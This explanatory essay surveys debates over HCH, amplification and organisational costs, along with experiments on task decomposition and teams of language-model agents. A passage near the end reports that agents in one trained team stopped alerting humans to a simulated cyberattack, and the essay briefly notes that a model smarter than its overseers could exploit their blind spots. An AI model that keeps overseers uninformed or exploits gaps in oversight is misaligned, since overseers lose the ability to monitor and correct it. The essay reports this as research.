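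- IDA, which alternates delegation with training, could approximate enormous trees. With two subquestions per worker, 100 rounds would correspond to about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰, and such a tree could use strategies that no human organisation could try.

A fourth difference from the same discussion is that outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can often ignore. A tree of AI workers might escape this burden.

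Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if an HCH-like system depends on them, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them with people now. Leavitt's circle groups illustrate why procedures could matter, since they had the fastest possible network but never agreed on how to use it. Wentworth found the first reason less convincing, because many proposals train AI to imitate people, and imitations may inherit people's habits, such as hiding evidence against their own answers.

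He rejected the argument from size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and anyone can claim that a trend will reverse at a scale nobody has seen. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if moderately large teams already do at least slightly better than individuals. He expected teams of copies would, if they had time to learn a procedure and adapt it to their needs.

The two disagree less than their general positions suggest. Wentworth thinks a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. He imagines the copies working in small groups, writing to other groups on a forum and offering rewards for solutions to particular problems, and he expects them to refuse to work as a bureaucracy. The disagreement is mainly about very small pieces of work and rigid trees, and much less about whether copies can usefully cooperate.

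### Costs that shared aims do not remove

The strong version of Dai's claim, that organisational inefficiencies would mostly disappear if interests didn't conflict, is hard to maintain. Models in team theory assume shared interests and still produce large losses. In Dessein and Santos's model, for example, ten specialists whose messages get through half the time lose 82% of the value of their local knowledge.

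Hierarchy can make sense even when people share the same goals. Garicano and Prat describe a result by Segal about two such people who have to agree on a joint plan. Each has different information about which plans would work, and a plan succeeds only if it is acceptable given what both of them know. The simplest method is authority, in which one person picks a plan and tells the other. Segal proved that, for some large problems of this kind, doing noticeably better than authority takes exponentially more communication.

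A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and two people each have independent information that rules out all but about 1,000 of them. On average, one plan suits both people. The first person can name a plan in 20 bits, but a plan they pick alone has only a 0.1% chance of suiting the second. If they send their whole list of acceptable plans, the second person can find any plan that suits both, but the list takes about 20,000 bits. With a trillion plans, of which each person can accept one in a million, naming a plan takes 40 bits and sending the list takes 40 million.

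People with identical aims might therefore reasonably accept a boss whose orders are often poor. This result depends on the two people's information being unrelated. Garicano and Prat note that useful prior knowledge or a suitable shared language could make communication much easier. Copies of one AI model may have both the knowledge and the language.

However, the example also supports the weaker version of Dai's argument. Forty million bits is only five megabytes, which a computer can easily handle. A tree could give each of the million plans on the first list to a different node and have it check the second person's information. This would bankrupt an organisation that had to pay people to do it, but if the labour is free, the only consequence is a large tree.

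Extra nodes can also reduce many of the problems in earlier models. They can compare every pair of documents, repeat work to catch independent mistakes, or translate between two specialised vocabularies. A tree can also compensate for unreliable messages by sending each one several times. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of arriving, sending ten copies raises the chance that at least one arrives to 99.9%. In the ten-specialist example, each specialist could then act on about 99% of their local news.

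However, extra nodes can't shorten a task's critical path or help a node judge a set of documents that it can neither read in full nor summarise. Byrnes's design problems may involve both difficulties, because engineers discover connections as they work and need a lot of background to recognise them.

### Recognising a good answer

The most important limit on what free labour can achieve may be the ability to choose between answers. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right. A thousand independent attempts would include ten right answers on average, and almost certainly at least one. If the problem is to find the factors of a large number, a node can multiply each proposed pair and keep one that works. But if right and wrong answers look equally convincing, picking one still succeeds only 1% of the time, however many attempts the tree makes.

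This is the simplest form of Wentworth's argument that people who can't recognise expertise can't tell which critics to trust either.

Even weak judgement could be enough if checks were independent. Suppose a right answer is twice as likely as a wrong one to pass each check. An answer that starts with a 1% chance of being right would be more than 99% likely to be right after passing 14 checks. Few answers would pass them all, but a tree with free labour can produce as many answers as it needs. However, copies with the same gaps in their knowledge are unlikely to provide 14 independent checks. A right answer that uses an unfamiliar method might look wrong to every one of them.

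Shared aims may even make people check each other's work less. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which a listener can examine an argument or rely on cues about the speaker, such as reputation. A mathematician can check a proof line by line or accept the theorem because its author is trustworthy. The more closely the speaker's and listener's interests align, the more the listener relies on cues. This saves effort when the speaker is competent, but a well-meaning speaker can still make mistakes.

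Wentworth illustrates the problem with a business owner who asks a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not the business. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. He has seen the same advantage in product designers who can program and people who understand mortgages.

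The comparison matters for AI because Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, has proposed experiments called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more about a subject than they do and try to match an expert's results. Wentworth expects this to be difficult for the same reasons that owners and lawyers struggle. One reader replied that sandwiching is better understood as a test of oversight methods, since researchers can hold back the experts' answers and use them to score any method, including ones that don't split the task.

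Wentworth's examples are based on impressions, and nobody in the discussion offered measurements. They also set a high standard, since a contract may be worse than one a legally trained owner would write and still be much better than an owner without that training could write alone. That would be a success for many practical uses of AI, but it may not be enough for safety, because a model that knows more than its overseers could exploit the points they don't understand.

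### Unlimited trees and affordable ones

Joe Collman argues that comparing HCH to a bureaucracy confuses inefficiency with inability. A giant bureaucracy has to pay for every check, so it couldn't spend 99% of its effort on finding mistakes, but HCH could. HCH could also copy a hand-picked team with good tools and plenty of data instead of one person. Collman doesn't claim that this version of HCH could solve every problem, but he sees no strong reason why a careful team would give a wrong answer when it could admit its limits and suggest what to try next.

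Wentworth replied that defenders always seem to answer a new problem by saying what the people in the tree could do about it. The scheme then depends on those people thinking of everything on a long, unwritten list, and he wants to see the list before relying on them. Collman answered that the list is why the system includes people, since researchers would hardly need an overseer if they could write down everything a good one must do.

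Neither side can prove the other wrong by argument alone. Wentworth acknowledges that his objection also applies to a person's own reasoning, since nobody can list everything they have failed to consider. But people have to rely on their own reasoning anyway, while a tree of short tasks is a new method that might overlook more. Its advocates would have to show that it doesn't miss things a person would notice by working on the whole problem for longer.

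Collman thinks the comparison with bureaucracies is more damaging to IDA and other schemes that people could train in practice, because these can't use an elaborate community of critics for every question. Suppose each round of training lets a person ask 50 subquestions. If 99% of them are used for checking, the person has half a question left for the problem itself. Some extra care is still practical, because making human demonstrations more thorough multiplies their cost by a fixed factor, and a trained model can then reproduce the careful behaviour at low cost. But the model has to learn that behaviour accurately, and each round still allows only a limited number of checks.

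## Experiments in which language models follow a decomposition

Researchers can test some of these disagreements directly with language models, because they can run as many identical copies of a model as they can pay for and control exactly what each copy reads. One line of experiments arranges the copies in rigid trees and chains. A program, a person or the model itself splits the task, and each copy works on its own piece and passes on an answer, but the copies don't converse freely as a team of agents would.

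### From toy algorithms to whole books

Christiano and colleagues began in 2018 with toy tasks and a hand-written decomposer. Some tasks had an obvious split. For example, to sum a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks, the decomposer filled the first blank with 0, then with 1, and added the two resulting sums.

The task of finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points had no such split. The decomposer asked the model for the first stop on the route, found an alternative, and kept whichever was closer to the destination according to the model's answers. Because this procedure starts by asking the original question again, a tree that expanded every question would never finish. The decomposition still worked for training because each answer only had to be a little better than the last. But the model in training had access to the whole network, so the experiments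 didn't test what workers with little context can do.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, tested decomposition on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. On simple nested arithmetic, GPT-3 was right 15% of the time when it answered at once and 66% when it wrote out each step. With two more levels of nesting, these figures fell to 2% and 17%. In a branching version, separate calls split each problem and combined the answers. Accuracy was 22% with one level, 6% with two and 1% with three, though the published prompts contain mistakes, such as 35 + 38 = 76, that may have lowered accuracy. On word problems with five possible answers, where the difficulty was in seeing which calculations to do, writing out steps gave 22% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

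Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to novels, most of them far too long for GPT-3, which could read 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into sections, and the model reduced each section to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating the process until it had a summary of the whole book. For each summary, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The people who trained the model judged each summary only against the text the model had just read. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

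Pairs of people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. The best model's summaries scored a six over 5% of the time and a five over 15% of the time, but on average they scored well below summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than those from any individual task, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

Some of the losses came from missing context. The model misread a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand, reporting a marriage proposal. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mystery novels, where a detail turns out to matter only later, and with love or resentment that builds slowly, where each sign is too minor for a chapter summary. The model's summaries often read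 like lists of events.

The summaries one level below the final one still contained much of the detail it left out. A separate model that answered questions about the stories scored 21.0 for word overlap with the correct answers when it read those summaries, and 18.5 when it read only the final one. A reader with access to the tree of summaries could also trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage.

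### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

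Each call to GPT-4.1 mini produced one move. The model received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a two-part rule. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went to the next call. Together they are a compact summary, because even after half a million moves, the next one depends on nothing else that came before.

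At each step, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of getting every move right. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, which would raise the chance to about 99.9%.

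The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. A million steps therefore cost about 2,000 times as much as a thousand, because there are 1,000 times as many steps and each needs about twice as many votes. The votes on a step can be collected in parallel, but the steps must be taken in order, so the critical path still has over a million steps.

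This was affordable only because the pieces were small. If a call produces many moves, its vote helps only if all of them are right. With 99% accuracy per move and a 95% target for the whole puzzle, the paper's formulas imply that giving each call 100 moves would double the cost, and giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 17,000.

The errors weren't completely independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so the system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. At step 10,241, the model repeatedly read one peg's disks from the wrong end, and the right answer won only after 18 rounds of voting. If the model had made this mistake in most of its answers, voting would have selected the wrong answer.

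A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could devise one. They also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the model's accuracy beforehand and choose k to suit it. The experiment is strong evidence that voting at every step can control errors over a very long task, but we learn little from it about how to find the steps.

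### Three sources of error on long texts

Few documents divide as neatly as this puzzle. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied systems in which workers each read part of a text and a manager combines their answers. They wrote the system's score, as a share of a perfect score, as a product of three terms:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

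- ρ_task is the share that the best possible manager could achieve from perfect partial answers. It falls below 1 when the parts depend on each other in ways the partial answers can't convey.
- ρ_agg is the share of this that the actual manager achieves from the same perfect answers.
- ρ_model is the share that remains when real workers, who get confused by long inputs, replace perfect ones.

If these are 90%, 80% and 90%, the system achieves about 65% of a perfect score. Perfect workers would raise this only to 72%.

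Combining can go wrong when the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose the parts are {1, 2, 9} and {5, 6, 7}. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its part, the manager receives 2 and 6 and may well answer 6. If each worker reports its two smallest numbers, the manager can see that the answer is 2. Xu and colleagues had a planning model rewrite the instructions in this way, which clearly improved results. They count the improvement as better combining, but the categories overlap in practice, because even a perfect manager is limited by what the workers report.

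Their results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, show how the best size of part depends on the task. Each text had 128,000 tokens, and the scores are out of 100:

| Task | Whole text at once | 64,000-token parts | 16,000-token parts | 1,000-token parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stored value | 15 | 91 | 100 | 99 |
| Finding the kth largest or smallest number | 9 | 39 | 57 | 47 |
| Answering questions about a text | 56 | 41 | 63 | 44 |
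| Summarising | 19 | 21 | 24 | 16 |
| Identifying a masked character in a script | 18 | 17 | 7 | 4 |

On the number task, GPT-4o scored only 33 when given the whole list, so a weaker model working in parts could beat it. Very small parts were usually worse than medium ones. Overlapping neighbouring parts by 1,000 tokens didn't solve the problem, and it lowered the question-answering score from 63 to 54.

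Splitting the script never helped this model identify characters, and the score fell steadily as the parts got smaller. One would expect this if the clues are spread through the script. But the model also did badly with the whole script, so dependence between parts can't be the only difficulty.

Xu and colleagues also proved that splitting a long enough text must outperform processing it whole if a single model's loss, measured as −log ρ, grows faster than the length of the text and the loss added by each part stays below a fixed limit. Splitting can still score poorly in these cases, because small losses from many parts add up. The length at which splitting becomes better also depends on the model. GPT-4o could already look up stored values perfectly in texts of 128,000 tokens, so splitting could not improve its score.

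### Models that write their own splits

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model control how a text is split. Their system stores the text in a programming environment, where the model can refer to it without taking it all in as input. The model initially sees only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and call other models on the pieces, and it can put these calls inside a loop.

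One test, OOLONG, requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and then count or compare the classes. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The scores below are out of 100, and GPT-5 delegated to the smaller GPT-5 mini:

| Arrangement | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
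| Stored text, no delegation | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of delegation | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The lists in the pairs test had 32,000 tokens, well within GPT-5's limit of 272,000, so GPT-5 didn't fail for lack of room. The test resembles the search for contradictions in the archive, except that here each entry can be summarized by its class. Once other models have classified the entries, ordinary code can compare every pair.

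Extra levels helped GPT-5 but usually hurt Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model that often made syntax errors in its code. With more levels, the models it called could make these errors too. The tests were also small. GPT-5's gain from one level of delegation on OOLONG was equivalent to about six of the 50 questions, and the pairs test had only 20 questions.

On some tasks, storing the text mattered much more than delegating. In a search through 1,000 documents totaling at least six million tokens, GPT-5 scored 88.0 without delegation and 91.3 with one level of delegation. A coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0.

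Delegation could also be expensive. On OOLONG, the average cost per question rose from $0.14 when GPT-5 read the text directly to $0.43 with one level of delegation and $1.10 with two. Costs varied widely between runs. The median run generally cost less than reading directly, but a few runs made a great many calls when the model had trouble finding an answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts, with and without hints about how to split them:

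| Subject | Model alone | With delegation | With delegation and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

When GPT-5.2 had to decide how to split the task itself, it did far worse in mathematics and computer science than it did alone. With hints, it did better in every subject. Some of the improvement in logic and chess may come from running code, which the model couldn't do when working alone. But code was available both with and without hints, so the difference between the last two columns shows how much a good plan helps.

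A model can also split simple tasks with much less guidance. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, gave Llama 3 70B examples of how to split, solve and merge other kinds of problems. The model labels its subproblems so that one subproblem can use another's answer, as in "Reverse the following list: {P-1}". Each call receives only its own subproblem, not the questions above it.

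One experiment compared splitting a task with having the model reason step by step several times and choose the most consistent answer. Both methods were allowed the same amount of computation. When the task was to join a given letter from each word in a list, splitting did worse on short lists but became the better method somewhere between ten and 20 words. When the model had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, splitting became better between five and seven words. On shorter lists, the extra chances to make mistakes while splitting and merging outweighed the benefit of easier pieces.

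The model sometimes labelled a dependency wrongly, so a call could receive the instruction to reverse a list but not the list itself. This kind of mistake is more likely when subtasks are self-contained. The merging step could often fix such an obvious omission because its instructions allowed it to correct earlier answers. But ordinary errors in the lowest-level subtasks often carried over to the final result.

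Meyerson and colleagues tried a more cautious version on multiplication. Several copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem into two, and other copies voted on the proposals and on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of six-digit ones. Multiplication has well-known methods, though, so the model didn't have to invent one.

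### When good steps make a bad whole

A model can do each step well and still fail to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to update data structures, which programs use to store information. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while others practised sequences in which each operation starts from the result of the last. The models trained on problems of length five to ten and were tested on problems of length up to 30.

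Training on single operations generally made models better at them but helped little with sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on both. The gap was widest for segment trees, which store a result, such as a total, for successively larger ranges of a list. All the models handled single operations almost perfectly, but as the lists grew, the accuracy of models trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on whole trees. Models trained on whole trees did much better, though their accuracy also declined sharply.

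Accumulated small errors can't easily explain this. A segment tree for 30 numbers has 59 nodes, so a model that got each node right 99% of the time would build the whole tree correctly about 55% of the time. He and colleagues attribute the failures partly to situations that practice on single operations doesn't cover. They also point out that a model building a segment tree has to find and combine results from earlier in its text. In a tree of separate workers, each parent would receive only the results it needs, so these failures don't show that such a tree would fail.

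Another experiment from 2026 supports separating the steps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model read the full record of the calculation so far, while the other read only the current subproblem. Both learned from the same calculations, which were up to 595 tokens long:

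| Length of test calculation | Full record | Current subproblem only |
|---|---|---|
| Half to all of the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times the limit | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The model with the full record soon did about as well as chance, which is one in ten because each answer is a single digit. Yang and colleagues explain that extra context lets a model learn shortcuts. If an intermediate result in the training examples often equals the final answer, the model can learn to copy it, which stops working when the surrounding calculation changes. The model that never saw the other results couldn't learn this shortcut, and its accuracy fell only on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were also longer than any in training.

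Separation only partly protects a node against unfamiliar inputs, because its inputs come from other nodes and change whenever those nodes do. Wu and colleagues had this problem with book summaries, because each newly trained model produced summaries unlike the ones it had learned to combine. The effect was worst near the top of the tree. Training on the full tree was not clearly better than training on its first branch, and their last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

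### Known plans, checkable steps and shared context

These experiments differ in whether workers had a good plan, how easily anyone could check a step, and how much each worker needed to know about the rest of the task:

| Task | Source of the plan | Checking a step | What a worker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | Researchers | Easy | A rule and the current position | Every move right |
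| Finding the kth number | Planning model | Easy | Its own part of the list | Large gain |
| Comparing pairs of entries | The model itself | Fairly easy | One entry at a time | Large gain for GPT-5 |
| Summarising novels | Researchers | Hard without the wider story | Events elsewhere in the book | Usually worse than people |
| Identifying a character | Planning model | Hard | Clues from the whole script | No gain for Llama |

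The clearest successes had all three advantages, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed. The best evidence that a plan matters comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2, which changed only the hints and kept the model and the problems the same. Xu and colleagues varied how much of a text each worker could read, and the effect ranged from almost nothing for looking up a value to a severe loss for identifying a character. None of these experiments varied how easy it was to check a step while keeping the rest of the task the same.

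The choice of tasks also favours decomposition. Researchers like problems that a computer can score automatically, and an ordinary program could solve many of these, including the puzzle, the number search and the multiplications. Amplification is meant for questions that no program can score. Summarising novels comes closest to that, and Wu and colleagues had to pay people to read 40 novels to judge the summaries.

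## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Unlike most of the copies in those experiments, agents in a team can message each other and edit the same files while they work with tools such as a search engine or a command line. A team therefore resembles a firm more closely than a tree of isolated copies does, so it is a better test of the economists' models.

### A company of copies

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive, plans a team for the task and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, with different job descriptions such as data engineer or critic. All the copies share files, a message board and an archive for longer documents, and each can see the complete record of what any other has read and written.

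The training closely matched the assumptions of team theory. Each organisation earned a single reward, and every member received the same credit for it regardless of contribution. Teams that got more done before a deadline earned more, which gave the model a reason to divide work. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. The training also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than they could, so the amount of hiring is weak evidence of how useful colleagues were.

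Zarov and colleagues then tested the model alone and with different numbers of hires. They added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to write as many tokens as the eight-hire team before it could submit an answer. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy chose among their answers. The scores are percentages:

| Test | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
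|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp (obscure facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| IMO-ProofBench (hard proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
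| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Teams helped most with work that divides easily. Scores for professional work and research reports rose with every increase in team size. On proofs, most of the gain came from the first two agents added, and the score peaked at four. Large teams did worse than a single agent on both coding tests in the table, but the drop on Terminal-Bench was only six of 89 tasks, and the model attempted each task once. The single agent given the same number of tokens lost almost as much, so poor coordination may not be the cause.

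The eight-hire team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score was 3.6 points higher. Two other models that lacked this training each did worse in the same kind of organisation than alone on 12 of the 16. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that copies would need time to learn a procedure, though the two models may just have been unfamiliar with the tools. The comparison between trained teams and single agents may also favour the teams, because about 90% of the training tokens came from team runs, and Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train a matching model that always worked alone.

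### What the extra computation buys

On most tests, the eight-hire team wrote four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent, so it might have done better just because it did more computation. In an equal-compute comparison, the single agent could use as many tokens as the team. On the 11 tests where the team had beaten the ordinary single agent, the extra tokens gave the single agent about four fifths of the team's gain.

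Eight separate agents also averaged within a point of the team. The separate agents did better at finding obscure facts, where one of the eight attempts often succeeds and the copy that chooses among them can recognise the right answer. The team did much better at professional work, where the answer has to combine several pieces.

The team's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues replayed each run as if every agent could read 15,000 tokens per second and write 50, added the time its tools took, and measured the longest chain of dependent work. By this measure, a proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent with the same number of tokens 132 minutes. A software repair took the team 46 minutes and the single agent 187. On average, the single agent took about three times as long as the team. Eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team, partly because someone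 had to wait for the slowest and then read all eight attempts.

Nine agents didn't finish in a ninth of the time because much of the work was still sequential. On most tests, between 26% and 50% of the team's tokens were on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that had to run one after another, compared with all of the single agent's tokens. On short medical questions, 65% of the team's tokens were on the critical path, and the team took three times as long as an ordinary single agent.

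Teams also spend time on hiring and planning at the start. When Zarov and colleagues gave an earlier version of the model a fixed period to research a report, the single agent did better with three minutes and the team did better with five, ten or 20. On open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, teams with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours. Their final leads were only 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively, and the eight-hire team finished slightly behind the single agent.

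Other equal-compute comparisons are less favourable to teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require several linked facts. With a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent got 55.1% right and a team working in sequence got 50.7%. With only 100 tokens, the team got 46.2% and the single agent got 33.3%. But at that budget the team wrote 527 words of visible text per question, compared with 138 for the single agent, so it probably did some of its reasoning outside the budget.

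### Measuring the cost of coordination

Zarov and colleagues used two simple formulas for the share of time a team spends on coordination. Suppose each working relationship takes up a fraction c of both agents' time. If all n agents deal with each other, each has n − 1 relationships, so coordination takes

c(n − 1)

of everyone's time. A tree has only n − 1 relationships in total. Each one uses two agents' time, so the average share is

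2c(n − 1)/n.

The first formula grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 2c.

They compared both formulas with the model's behaviour on long software and betting tasks near the end of training. Coordination included messages, hiring, reading colleagues' records and using the archive. Its share of working time rose from 12% when the team could hire one specialist to 30% when it could hire eight. The results for three team sizes, with the best-fitting value of c for each formula, are:

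| Agents, including the chief executive | Measured share | Tree (c = 0.162) | Full network (c = 0.048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% |

The tree formula explains 88% of the variation across team sizes, while the full-network formula fits worse than assuming the same share for every team. If the full-network formula were right, a team of 22 would have no time left for work. Under the tree formula, the share never exceeds about 32% of working time, whatever the team's size, but the largest team in this experiment had nine agents.

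Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the tree formula's better fit depends on how they count use of the archive. Treating it as ordinary work lowers the average share from 21% to 12.5%. The contacts also didn't form a pure tree. Specialists spent only about 1% to 3% of their time dealing with the chief executive, whatever the size of the team. In larger teams, the time they spent dealing with each other rose from under 5% to about 12% during training. The share grew slowly because each specialist dealt with only a few colleagues, not because everything went through a manager.

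Small teams earned the highest rewards when they spent 5% to 15% of their time coordinating, and larger teams when they spent 15% to 20%. Teams that barely coordinated did worse than average. So did teams that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating, though this may be partly because harder tasks needed more discussion.

Zarov and colleagues combine these costs in a formula for how long a team takes compared with a single agent:

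(1 − p) + p/(nφρ) + d.

Here p is the share of the task that agents can do in parallel, φ is the share of their time they spend on the task itself, ρ is the share of parallel work that is useful and not duplicated, and d is the delay that coordination adds. Suppose nine agents spend 70% of their time on the task, waste a fifth of their parallel work and add a delay of 5%. If 90% of the task is parallel, they need 33% of the single agent's time, compared with 20% if there were no coordination losses. If only half the task is parallel, they need 65%, and eliminating coordination losses would lower this only to 56%. For tasks of the second kind, the length of the critical path matters much more than coordination losses.

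Token use may grow faster in other set-ups. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of agents building web applications, found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token counts don't measure the quality of the applications.

### Leads who build

At the start of training, every specialist typically reported to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive increasingly hired leads. On software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%, and a similar change occurred on tasks outside the training set.

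These leads became information hubs, as Bolton and Dewatripont's theory predicts. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's and sent the lead 3.3 times as many messages. The chief executive read the lead's record 25 times as often as other specialists' records and gave those specialists much less attention than it did in teams without a lead.

However, the leads did most of the building themselves, whereas managers in Radner's model mainly summarise other people's work. A lead took twice as many productive actions as other specialists and devoted only 6.5% of its actions to coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Zarov and colleagues compare this to a surgical team, in which one person does the central work and the others support them. The software engineer Fred Brooks credited this idea to Harlan Mills.

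The teams' plans changed in the same direction. Early in training, 71% of plans for building software from scratch divided the program into components and gave them to different agents. By the end, 36% did. Plans in which one agent wrote most of the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. This shift away from the more obvious way of dividing the work agrees with Steven Byrnes's view that somebody has to understand the whole design. But the experiment didn't test the two kinds of plan against each other, so the shift doesn't prove that having one agent write most of the code worked better.

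Agents also checked each other's work more. The share of teams with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes of judgement, but many of the useful reviews relied on a calculation or a counterexample. On one optical design, a specialist reported a score of 0.168, but a reviewer recalculated it from the data files and got 0.0015. The specialist then found an error in its own program. Reviews could be wrong too. One agent mistook a ring of four carbon atoms for a ring of three and wrongly corrected a colleague's reading of the molecule.

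Sharing a reward did not make the copies reliable partners in other situations. Zarov and colleagues had eight of them play a game in which everyone does best if at least six choose "stag", while "hare" gives a smaller but guaranteed payment. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payment, but they did not use more selfish language. Identical workers can therefore fail to coordinate just because they are unsure what the others will do, which counts against the stronger form of Wei Dai's argument about shared aims.

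The team also didn't always try to keep its overseers informed. Throughout training, agents refused to take part in a simulated cyberattack, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted a human fell from 77% to zero. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they didn't test that explanation.

### When messages are worth their cost

A stricter equal-compute comparison credits a team only if its messages produce answers that separate agents could not. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) works out how many separate agents could run on the tokens a team uses, then calculates the chance that at least one of them would be right. If the tokens are enough for four agents and each has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 76%. Choosing among the four answers, by voting or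 any other method, can't do better than this, so a team that does must have gained something from communicating.

On ordinary questions that every agent could read in full, the methods they tested for combining agents by discussion or delegation did no better than a vote among separate agents with the same budget. To see when messages do help, they used 65 decisions for which four agents each held some of the important facts, while the facts known to everyone pointed to a wrong answer. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, were:

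| Arrangement | Correct | Cost, in separate agents | Chance that any of those agents is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
| Two rounds of debate | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Forwarding facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |
| One message each, no transfers | 49.6% | 20.3 | 79.6% |
| One message each, transfers allowed | 67.7% | 21.3 | 80.1% |
| Designed hub | 86.3% | 11.3 | 73.3% |

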